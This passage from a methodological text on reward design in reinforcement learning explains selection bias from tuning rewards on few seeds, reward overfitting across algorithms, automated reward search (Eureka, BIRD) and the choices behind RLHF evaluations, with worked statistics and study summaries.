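About three quarters of the 20 averages will fall between 0.55 and 0.65, but the researcher publishes the highest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected published score is

0.60 + 1.867 × 0.0447 ≈ 0.6835

New arms trained with the winning reward on fresh seeds average 0.60 again. The 8-point drop from the best score is that score's selection bias. The table gives the bias, in percentage points, for other numbers of rewards and seeds.

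| Rewards tried | 1 seed each | 5 seeds each | 20 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

Going from 20 rewards to 100 adds less than 3 points at five seeds each. Using four times as many seeds halves the bias.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this maximization bias. They point out that researchers can report ever higher performance for an unchanged algorithm by trying more configurations, even if all the configurations are equally good. Decision analysts see the same effect when people choose among investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

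### When some rewards really are better

Rewards usually differ in their true scores. Suppose the true scores of the 20 rewards vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation t of 0.10. A measured score is a true score plus noise with standard deviation s, so measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), or about 0.110. The highest of the 20 measured scores now exceeds the average by 1.867 × 0.110, or about 0.205, and the researcher publishes about 0.805.

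To find out how much of that lead is real, take any one reward and ask what its measured score implies about its true score:

expected true score = 0.60 + t²/(t² + s²) × (measured score − 0.60)

The fraction t²/(t² + s²) is 0.010/0.012, or five sixths. It also applies to the winning reward, because the researcher chose that reward using only measured scores. About 0.170 of the lead is therefore a real gain from tuning, and the other 0.034 is bias that inflates the published figure. The winning reward should have a success rate of about 0.77 on fresh seeds.

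The bias is c × s²/√(t² + s²), where c is 1.87 for 20 rewards. It shrinks as the rewards spread further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) found the same pattern in their simulations, and it held after they corrected their numbers.

The eight button-pressing rewards mentioned earlier had success rates from 0% to 89%, which suggests a t of about 0.30. If scores there varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the winning reward's score would be only about 4.5 points too high, even with one run per reward. In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, scores varied more between runs than between rewards, so with few runs most of the winner's lead would come from luck.

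Tuning may start like the button task and end like *Why2Speak*, because a designer soon discards the bad rewards and then chooses among good ones. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found a similar pattern for hyperparameters. They trained policies on recorded data, with up to 200 configurations for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of pairings, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Each configuration had only one run, so its score included seed noise, and much of the ranking of the best ones was probably luck.

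Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the bias by adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. The formula above is a simple version. A reader can use it if the paper reports all 20 scores and the variation between seeds, because subtracting s² from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of t². If the paper reports only the best score, the reader has no average to adjust it toward.

### Where the assumptions fail

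These calculations assume that noise and true scores follow normal distributions, and that each reward's noise and true score are independent of every other's. Reinforcement learning often violates both assumptions.

Training can work or fail with little in between. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same algorithm 250 times on a pole-balancing task. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and the rest around 250. Suppose each robot arm, whichever reward trained it, has an even chance of succeeding in 90% of attempts or in 30%. The true score is still 0.60, but a reward scores 0.90 if all five of its arms turn out well. With 20 equally good rewards, there is a 47% chance that at least one scores 0.90.

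Researchers also often reuse the same five seeds for every reward. A seed that raises every reward's score by the same amount gives none of them an advantage. If the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.5, the bias in the example with equal rewards falls from 8.4 points to 5.9.

Tuning by hand also differs from the model because the researcher revises each reward to make the next and stops when the result looks good. Suppose every version has a true score of 0.60, and the researcher keeps revising until a five-seed average reaches 0.65. This takes between seven and eight versions on average, and the final score averages 0.672, about 0.07 too high.

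### Luck in comparisons

Suppose the researcher tests each of the 20 rewards against an older method with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and none truly outperforms it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The tests would be independent only if each had new baseline runs, but researchers normally train the baseline once. If the baseline has as many runs as each reward, the chance of at least one false positive drops to about 34%. The expected number of false positives is still one, but they tend to occur together, because several rewards beat the baseline at once when its five runs score low by chance. A researcher who sees three rewards beat the baseline might take that as confirmation, although all three results depend on the same five baseline runs.

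The Bonferroni correction, which Patterson and colleagues describe in their 2023 guide, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to meet a threshold of 0.25%, which takes more runs. Researchers can instead choose the reward first, then train both methods on fresh seeds and test once, which brings the false-positive rate back to 5%.

### How noisy training has turned out to be

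Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained the same algorithm with the same settings ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look extreme, so the demonstration proves that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some papers reported only the best few of their runs. All the papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

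In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how scores vary with the number of runs on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller samples from those runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, took 50 to 100 runs to become stable. The published results may have ranked one pair of algorithms in the wrong order.

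Agarwal and colleagues also found a case where taking a maximum had created an apparent advance. The paper introducing an algorithm called CURL used a scoring method that involved a maximum, while most others averaged the scores at the end of training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results. They recommended publishing confidence intervals and replacing the median with the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies less.

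Patterson and colleagues (2024) studied noise and tuning together. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times for every hyperparameter setting, which gave them a reliable ranking. Then they simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs, and counted how often the ranking was wrong.

| Runs | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
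|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences between tasks are large, so no single number of seeds is enough everywhere.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much worse tuned settings perform on new seeds. They used automated tools to tune an algorithm on Acrobot, where lower scores are better. With one tuning seed, the settings found by a tool called DEHB scored 71 on that seed but 341 on new ones. Random search with three tuning seeds did much better, scoring 88 on those seeds and 99 on new ones. Extra seeds didn't reliably help, although the simple formula predicts they should. With five, DEHB's settings scored 79 on the tuning seeds and 465 on new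 ones. Eimer and colleagues warn that it is unfair for a paper to report its own method on the tuning seeds and the baselines on new seeds.

All of these experiments tuned hyperparameters or compared algorithms. The same arithmetic applies to choosing the best reward, but t and s could be quite different.

### Training again on fresh seeds

Researchers can correct for selection bias with a confirmatory run, in which they fix the reward and everything else, train again on new seeds, and report the result whatever it is. This gives an unbiased estimate of the score for the chosen reward. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues call this the two-stage approach and consider it much better than tuning by hand or in one stage.

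The chosen reward may still not be the best one. In the example where rewards differ, the best of the 20 has an expected true score of 0.787, while the one with the highest measured score has an expected true score of 0.770. A hundred fresh runs would measure the 0.770 very precisely, and a reader could mistake it for the best score the method can reach. The 2023 guide suggests resampling the tuning runs many times and repeating the choice each time, which shows how much the result depends on which reward happened to be chosen. A paper that claims only that this reward works doesn't need the resampling.

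Confirming a gap between two methods can take many runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, a researcher needs about 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 63 runs per method.

Changing the seed may also not be enough to show whether a result will replicate. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) separated the sources of variation in three training experiments by crossing three independent draws of training data with eight seeds. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. Researchers who change the seed but not the data could therefore get a reassuring result that another laboratory would not get with its own data.

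Fresh seeds also can't correct for a reward's fit to one environment, algorithm or judge. The "true score" so far has meant an average over seeds in a single setting. Suppose 40% of the variance in true scores comes from how well each reward suits that setting. About 7 of the winner's 17 real points would then disappear in other settings, but new runs in the original setting would still average 0.77.

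Retraining with fresh seeds also doesn't remove the advantage a method gains from extra tuning. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true scores for each method's possible rewards have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If a researcher picks the best of 20 rewards for the new method but tries only one for the old, with five seeds per reward, the new method will average 0.77 on fresh seeds and the old one 0.60. Trying five rewards for the old method would narrow the gap to about 0.06.

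### Reporting how long the search was

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed making the amount of tuning part of the result. They wanted researchers in language processing to publish a curve showing the best score they would expect after one try, two tries and so on, up to the number they made. The runs from the search itself supply the data. If V is the score of a randomly chosen try, the expected best of n tries is

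Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum covers every score v that the researcher observed. If five rewards scored 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the formula gives 0.60 for one try and 0.68 for two.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased downward, because the formula can count the same reward as both tries. Averaging the better score from every pair of different rewards gives 0.70 instead.

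The number of tries can change which method scores higher. When Dodge and colleagues classified movie reviews by sentiment, logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, and a neural network did better with more. Omi and colleagues studied reinforcement learning for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. Most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 tries, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle.

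The curve has two weaknesses when applied to reward tuning. It is meant for tries drawn at random, but a designer who revises a reward by hand learns from each attempt. It also shows the best *measured* score, including any luck, so a confirmatory run is still needed. Still, readers would learn much more from a list of every reward tried, with its score, than from the final reward alone.

### What papers do now

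Eimer and colleagues complained in 2023 that researchers rarely reported which seeds they had used for tuning. Some recent papers do better. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a tuning budget of 200 trials per run and keeps the tuning seeds separate from at least 1,000 evaluation seeds to avoid selection bias. Few laboratories could run that many trials and seeds on anything but small problems.

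Other papers from 2026 use between three and ten seeds. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* uses three and averages each run over its last 25 epochs, or rounds of training, which avoids picking a lucky moment. *PowerZooJax*, a benchmark for controlling power systems, uses five seeds with confidence intervals and paired tests. *Auditability Is Not One Property* uses eight and discloses that its main comparison is with a system chosen after the results were in.

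*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports results from ten seeds after checking what fewer would have shown. In 20-seed experiments on eight tasks, the average confidence interval shrank from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. A small spread across three runs is therefore weak evidence that training is stable.

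Training runs for language models cost more, and researchers economize in different ways. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. They took baseline scores from the original papers where the evaluation methods matched, so those baselines had whatever tuning their own developers gave them. Their smaller model scored on average 1.4 points higher than the closest rival trained only on final answers.

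In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models to write code, mostly with three to five seeds per method, and labeled a single-seed result as a pilot. With the larger model, the success rate ended each 20-step training round about 17 points below its peak in that round. Reporting the peak instead of the final rate could raise a score by more than most new methods do.

*MLToolBench* (2026) avoids choosing among checkpoints by testing the final one from every run. Its baseline succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks with three seeds, a standard deviation of 1 point. If runs always varied that little, the best of 20 equally good rewards with one run each would score about 2 points too high. That is much less than the paper's new method's lead of 20.8 points on tasks like those in training. But the three runs started from the same partly trained model, so the standard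 deviation leaves out any variation from the earlier training.

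## Whether a tuned reward works outside the setting it was tuned in

Retraining on fresh seeds tests a reward with only one algorithm, one group of settings and one environment. The same reward might do much worse with others.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this directly, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They began by surveying 24 practitioners from two companies' AI research divisions and two American universities. For their most recent reward function, 22 had refined it by trial and error, 18 had judged it by watching the agent after training, and 7 had changed it because the agent had found a loophole.

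### A reward made of four numbers

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water, which they call Hungry Thirsty. As before, the task metric counts the time steps on which the agent isn't hungry, and the agent can't eat while thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and a meal satisfies the agent for only one step. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

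Booth and colleagues write each reward function as a list of four numbers, one each for when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] rewards exactly what the task metric counts. A designer who wants to encourage drinking can raise the second number or lower the first.

Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit if some other reward r₂ does worse in the learning contexts used for tuning but better across the wider range of contexts that matter:

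E[M(r₁, D₁)] > E[M(r₂, D₁)] and E[M(r₁, D)] < E[M(r₂, D)]

Here M is the score on the task metric, D₁ is the set of contexts used for tuning, and D is the wider distribution they come from. The definition is the same as the one for classifiers, except that rewards replace classifiers and learning contexts replace images.

A reward can make a comparison unfair without being overfit in this sense. In the earlier invented comparison, reward R₃ exaggerated the new method's lead over the baseline. But R₃ also had the highest average success rate across the two methods, 79.5%, so it isn't overfit if D weights the methods equally.

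### Rankings that barely agreed

Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped rewards that obviously favored staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again, and checked whether the same rewards ranked highest.

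To compare algorithms, they used a smaller set of 107 rewards, because the other three algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) train neural networks and take minutes per agent. Human experts had written all 107 in a separate part of the study, and each reward described the task correctly at least when food and water were close together.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It equals the share of reward pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0.

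| What changed between the two rankings | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
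| Algorithm, PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| Algorithm, A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means the two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A designer who learns that one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.8 therefore knows almost nothing about which is better at 0.5.

Some of this disagreement must come from seed noise, since even two rankings made in the same setting would differ somewhat. Booth and colleagues did not report by how much. When they retrained the most extreme cases, the differences persisted. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 well-fed time steps at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99, over 1,000 new runs in each setting. Another reward had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the original ten runs. In 30 new runs,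 the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but had shrunk by nearly half, as expected when a gap is selected for its size.

The scores also count every step of training, including the early episodes before the agent has learned anything. A reward that produces slow learning gets a low score even if the finished policy is excellent. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm is bound to affect how fast an agent learns, so these rankings probably vary more across such changes than rankings of finished policies would. Robotics papers usually report the finished policy's performance.

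### The winners did better than the rankings suggest

A designer needs only the top-ranked reward to carry over to a new setting, not the whole ranking. Booth and colleagues took the three best rewards from each setting and trained 1,000 new agents on each, both in that setting and in others. The table gives approximate average scores for the top reward at each discount factor.

| Reward chosen at | Tested at 0.99 | Tested at 0.8 | Tested at 0.5 |
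|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 81,000 | 88,000 | not tested |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 60,000 | not tested | 99,000 |

The reward chosen at a discount factor of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], worked at all three discount factors. At 0.8, it beat the reward chosen there, so that reward had probably ranked first because of lucky seeds. The reward chosen at 0.5 lost about 40% of its score when the discount factor changed to 0.99.

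Booth and colleagues emphasize that in 16 of 18 such comparisons, the reward chosen in a setting beat one chosen elsewhere, which supports their claim that the best reward depends on the learning context. But both exceptions came when the reward chosen at a discount factor of 0.99 was tested at the other discount factors against the rewards chosen there. So the near-zero correlations across 5,196 rewards, many of which no designer would write, are compatible with a few rewards that work almost everywhere. A designer who tunes in only one setting can't tell whether the chosen reward is one of them. Even the reward chosen at 0.99 did clearly worse than another when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, scoring about 54,000 against 77,000.

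The task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. Singh and colleagues had found that rewarding only the metric did very poorly with their algorithm in their version of the task.

### What thirty experts did

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could, with a $10 bonus for the ten best. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, watched the results and tried again. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all participants added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1].

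Of the 30 submitted rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would have eaten less than it could have when food and water were in opposite corners. One expert submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because drinking earns 0.3 at every step and leaving for the food risks losing 1 at every hungry and thirsty step on the way back. Most of the experts had ranked the four states by how desirable each seemed and assigned numbers to match, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

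With food and water in neighboring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. The program moved the food and water each time an expert trained a new agent, so an expert who happened to see easy layouts had no reason to suspect a problem. This looks like overfitting to the environment, but it could also be a mistake that a few more trials would have exposed.

In the study's best-known result, 15 of 22 experts overfit their rewards to an algorithm. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using PPO, A2C and DDQN with standard settings. They counted an expert as overfitting if any rejected reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 time steps, out of a possible million, with any of the three algorithms.

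That test is easy to fail. An expert who tried four rewards had nine chances to fail it, because each of the three rejected rewards was compared with the submitted one under three algorithms. The test also ignores the algorithm and settings the expert chose, so it can't show that the submitted reward was better where the expert tuned it, as the formal definition requires. An expert who simply picked a bad reward counts as overfitting. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, in an appendix, the count fell to 11 of 24. Some gaps were large by any measure, though. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

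This evidence all comes from one toy task with a reward of four numbers. A robot's reward may have a dozen terms, which gives a designer more ways to overfit, but the robot's task may also have a clearer goal. The study shows that a reward can substantially overfit its learning context, but it doesn't measure how much this happens for a typical robot arm.

Booth and colleagues recommend that researchers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Each algorithm in a comparison could then have its own learning reward while the stated problem stayed the same.

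### Which other settings should count

A reward for lifting cubes need not also teach a robot to swim, so whether a reward is overfit depends on D, the range of settings where it is supposed to work, which someone has to choose. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) address the same problem for learning algorithms in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, where they distinguish fitting from overfitting. A designer fits a method by specializing it for its intended settings at the expense of all others, which is desirable, and overfits it by specializing it for the test at the expense of the intended settings.

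An engineer who needs one robot arm to do one job can reasonably tune the reward to that arm. Whiteson and colleagues point out that research is seldom like this. Their example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Researchers use it to learn about algorithms, not because anyone needs a policy for it. A score therefore matters only if researchers can learn something from it about other problems.

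They thought reinforcement learning was especially prone to this kind of overfitting because a researcher with a simulator can generate as much experience as they like. After enough tuning, there is little left to discover about the test environment, whereas a researcher training image classifiers has a limited number of images and remains uncertain about the rest. In the extreme case, someone could write the best Mountain Car policy into the program and beat every algorithm that has to learn it.

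Their remedy is to test on environments the designer hasn't seen. The evaluator defines a distribution of environments, the designer tunes on some samples from it, and the final score comes from new samples. In the open version, the designer knows the distribution. In the secret version, the designer gets only a fixed set of tuning environments. This prevents tuning to a distribution that is itself only a guess, but it requires a trusted third party to run the test. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by the same researchers, describes such distributions as problem generators whose parameters specify the variation an algorithm should handle.

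Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on a method for dividing an agent's sensor readings into ranges. One variant adjusted the ranges as it learned, one used fixed ranges wide enough for every environment, and a third "cheater" got the correct ranges in advance. They made randomized versions of three standard tasks, stretching and distorting the sensor readings differently in each environment. They tuned every variant equally, trying 3,024 configurations on 25 sampled environments. They then ran each variant's best configuration once in each of 100 new environments.

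The adjusting variant beat the fixed one on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. The adjusting variant would have had no advantage on a single environment, because the designer could have found the correct range by experimenting. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favor the adjusting variant, so the experiment demonstrates the procedure but provides little evidence of how much published work is overfit.

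The same procedure would suit reward tuning. A researcher could tune a reward on arms that lift cubes of 25 different weights, then train new arms on 100 other weights with the reward fixed. Testing for the kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe would also require sampling learning rates and algorithms. All this would take many training runs, and the only benefit would be a more trustworthy score.

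### Four hundred rewards per task

Automated reward design makes the search visible, because the program's settings fix how many rewards it tries. The best-known program is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built around the language model GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
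2. The program trains one policy on each and scores the policies on the task metric.
3. It keeps the best reward and gives GPT-4 a summary of how each reward term and the task metric changed during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of the best reward, and the cycle repeats.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task. This produced 400 rewards for each task, compared with one written by the human experts who built the benchmark. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks.

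Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward and did the same for the human rewards, which removes most of the luck introduced by the search. They did not report the scores from the search itself, which would have been worth little because each candidate had only one training run.

Two steps in the evaluation still selected the best result. First, each run's score was its best out of ten checkpoints. This rule applied to every reward, but it helps most when scores fluctuate a lot during training, and Ma and colleagues observed that learning curves were less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with human ones. If a policy's score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between checkpoints, the best of ten will be about 8 points above its average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference is about 3. Second, the main results used the best of the five searches.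 If each search's five final runs were used both to choose the best search and to score it, some selection bias returned. With equally good rewards and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, that bias would be about 5 points.

The training settings, on the other hand, favored the human rewards. Ma and colleagues used the benchmark's settings unchanged, and other researchers had tuned them to make the human rewards work well. Eureka could adapt its rewards to the settings but could not change them. The comparison is therefore biased in both directions, and the bias toward Eureka would have to be large to explain its lead on most of the 29 tasks.

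Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on a running humanoid in a different simulator, where it wrote a new reward. That reward produced a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official one. This suggests that the search procedure works in another simulator, but it doesn't show whether a reward written for the first simulator would work there too.

### Which parts of the search matter

Researchers have since published many variations on Eureka, each with experiments showing that its additions help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests whether those additions still help elsewhere. Its software, BIRD, describes each method as a list of settings, so researchers can switch a single design choice on or off without changing anything else. The paper tested 30 choices this way on nine tasks, adding each to up to three existing methods.

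Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the checkpoint that scores highest on the candidate's own reward;
- summarizing the feedback that goes to the language model;
- judging candidates by task success;
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

If none of the 30 choices helped, about one would still look helpful by chance with 95% confidence intervals. Of the 30, 26 had small or uncertain effects, which doesn't mean they had no effect.

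Feedback on individual reward terms was not among the four, although Ma and colleagues had found that removing it lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6%. They had also concluded that revising rewards over several rounds was indispensable. When BIRD tested Eureka with a fixed budget of 16 rewards, spreading them over several rounds instead of writing them all at once made no visible difference on seven of ten tasks, but it helped on three harder ones. The two papers used different tasks, and BIRD used a language model three years newer, which may need less feedback. Whatever the reason, a component that was important in one setting did much less in another, as critics expect when researchers test causal claims only where they developed the method.

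BIRD also measured whether successive rewards came to resemble the benchmark's own reward. They mostly didn't, and rewards that resembled it more did not produce better policies. This fits Singh and colleagues' point that the best reward for training need not look like the measure of success.

### Twenty-four attempts on four tasks

In the same paper, the researchers then tried to improve a search method called RDA in a way that critics of reward tuning would find suspicious. RDA uses a model that can interpret images to observe the trained policy and rate how well it did the task. The researchers changed RDA step by step, compared each version with the original on four robot-arm tasks, and used their judgment to decide which version to build on. They tried 24 versions, most with three to five seeds per task, and stopped when the last one, which they named ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 in success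 rate.

The other 23 versions had scored between 0.17 below RDA and 0.15 above it, and led it by 0.02 on average. ERA-U's confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 0.32, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. If all 24 versions were no better than RDA and had errors of that size, the best of them would lead by about 0.1 on average. A reader who saw only the results on the four tasks would have good reason to expect about half of the gain to disappear.

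But the researchers also ran ERA-U on a wider set of 21 tasks from four benchmarks, which included assistive robots and walking humanoids. They added a variant called ERA-S, which ranks candidate rewards by the benchmark's own reward instead of the model's rating and had no tuning of its own. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second among the eight methods. Both kept their ranks when the researchers left out the four tasks used for tuning, and again when they left out all seven tasks used at any point in development.

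This is good evidence for the engineering view. The search had nearly every feature that worries critics, including many attempts, few seeds, choices made after seeing results and stopping at the first large gain. If it had mainly selected lucky seeds or quirks of the four tasks, the advantage should have vanished on tasks that played no part in the choice. Those tasks also used other learning algorithms, so the gain did not depend on a single one. The robot arms learned with PPO, the assistive robots with a variant of PPO and the humanoids with a different algorithm.

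Four of the tasks that the paper counts as held out were also among the nine used to test the 30 design choices. If those tests influenced ERA-U, the four were not completely new, and only ten held-out tasks would remain, including all of those with assistive robots and humanoids. ERA-U's lead was also an average, and older methods scored highest on seven of the 20 tasks where methods differed.

The held-out tasks provide less evidence about why ERA-U worked. The version two steps earlier had led RDA by only 0.01. ERA-U then changed how the program picks checkpoints, dropped a rule for stopping training early and increased the number of policies trained per search to 40. The 24 attempts can't show how much each change contributed, although the test of 30 design choices supports the new way of picking checkpoints.

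The rival methods didn't get 24 attempts at improvement either. The researchers ran them at a common budget, sometimes with fewer candidates or rounds than their developers had used. Held-out tasks can show that a tuned method has really improved, but not that it would beat an equally tuned rival.

ERA-U's way of searching for rewards carried over to new tasks. On each one, it wrote and tested up to 40 new rewards with the algorithm it was going to use. Booth and colleagues held a reward fixed and changed the algorithm, which is a much harder test. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that designers should expect to tune again when the setting changes. Booth and colleagues' result is the relevant one for a paper that reuses another group's finished reward with a new algorithm.

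### High scores for strange behavior

A gain can hold up on new tasks and still miss what the designer wanted, because the new tasks may measure success in the same flawed way. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 short videos of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them, and rated whether each robot completed its task and, for most tasks, how natural its behavior looked.

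On two tasks where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, the reward supplied with the task. The humanoids flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The reference reward was therefore at fault, because it rewards posture and speed but leaves out much of what people mean by walking. A search that tries many rewards just has more chances to find such behavior.

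The benchmark scores matched human judgment better on some tasks than on others. The correlation between the score and the raters' view of completion was 0.78 for robot arms that push buttons or open drawers, 0.36 for assistive robots, and 0.26 for humanoids. There were only two raters, both from the research team and with a stake in the results, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. On the humanoids, however, they gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings.

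Ma and colleagues had found the same gap with Eureka. They had a person describe in plain words what was wrong with how a humanoid ran, and the program revised the reward using those comments instead of the task metric. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of the 20 students who compared videos of the two preferred it.

How a learned behavior looks matters less for a simulated runner than for a robot that touches people. In one of BIRD's assistive tasks, a policy meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

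## RLHF, where the reward and the judge are both chosen

Researchers who train a simulated robot on a public benchmark usually accept the benchmark's success measure, even if it is flawed. RLHF aims to make a language model's answers more helpful to people but has no such measure, so researchers choose how to measure helpfulness as well as how to train for it. They pick the preference data, the reward model, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a length penalty, the checkpoint, the judge and the test prompts. With only two options for each of these seven choices, there are 128 possible studies.

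The judge is usually another language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) treats the judge's underlying model, prompt, output format and temperature (how random its output is) as settings to tune. Lambert reproduces a widely used judge prompt that tells the model to ignore answer length, and a researcher could reasonably leave that instruction out.

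A judge model can also become unavailable. *QUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training on written grading criteria, used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for its main results. After that model was retired, the researchers had to use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for further analyses and rescore every system included in them.

### The choices in one study

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three datasets to investigate why RLHF makes answers longer. The table covers their experiment on one of these, WebGPT, which contains human comparisons between long answers to general questions.

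| Decision | Main experiment | Alternative they tried |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | About 19,600 human-labeled examples | The same data balanced for length |
| Starting model | A public fine-tuned version of Llama-7B | None |
| Reward | A model that predicts which answer people prefer | A formula that counts only length |
| Drift penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.12 |
| Length penalty | None | A lower reward for longer answers |
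| Judge | 12 simulated annotators, run on OpenAI models | None |
| Test prompts | 500 kept out of training | None |

The drift penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Training maximizes

learned reward − λ × KL

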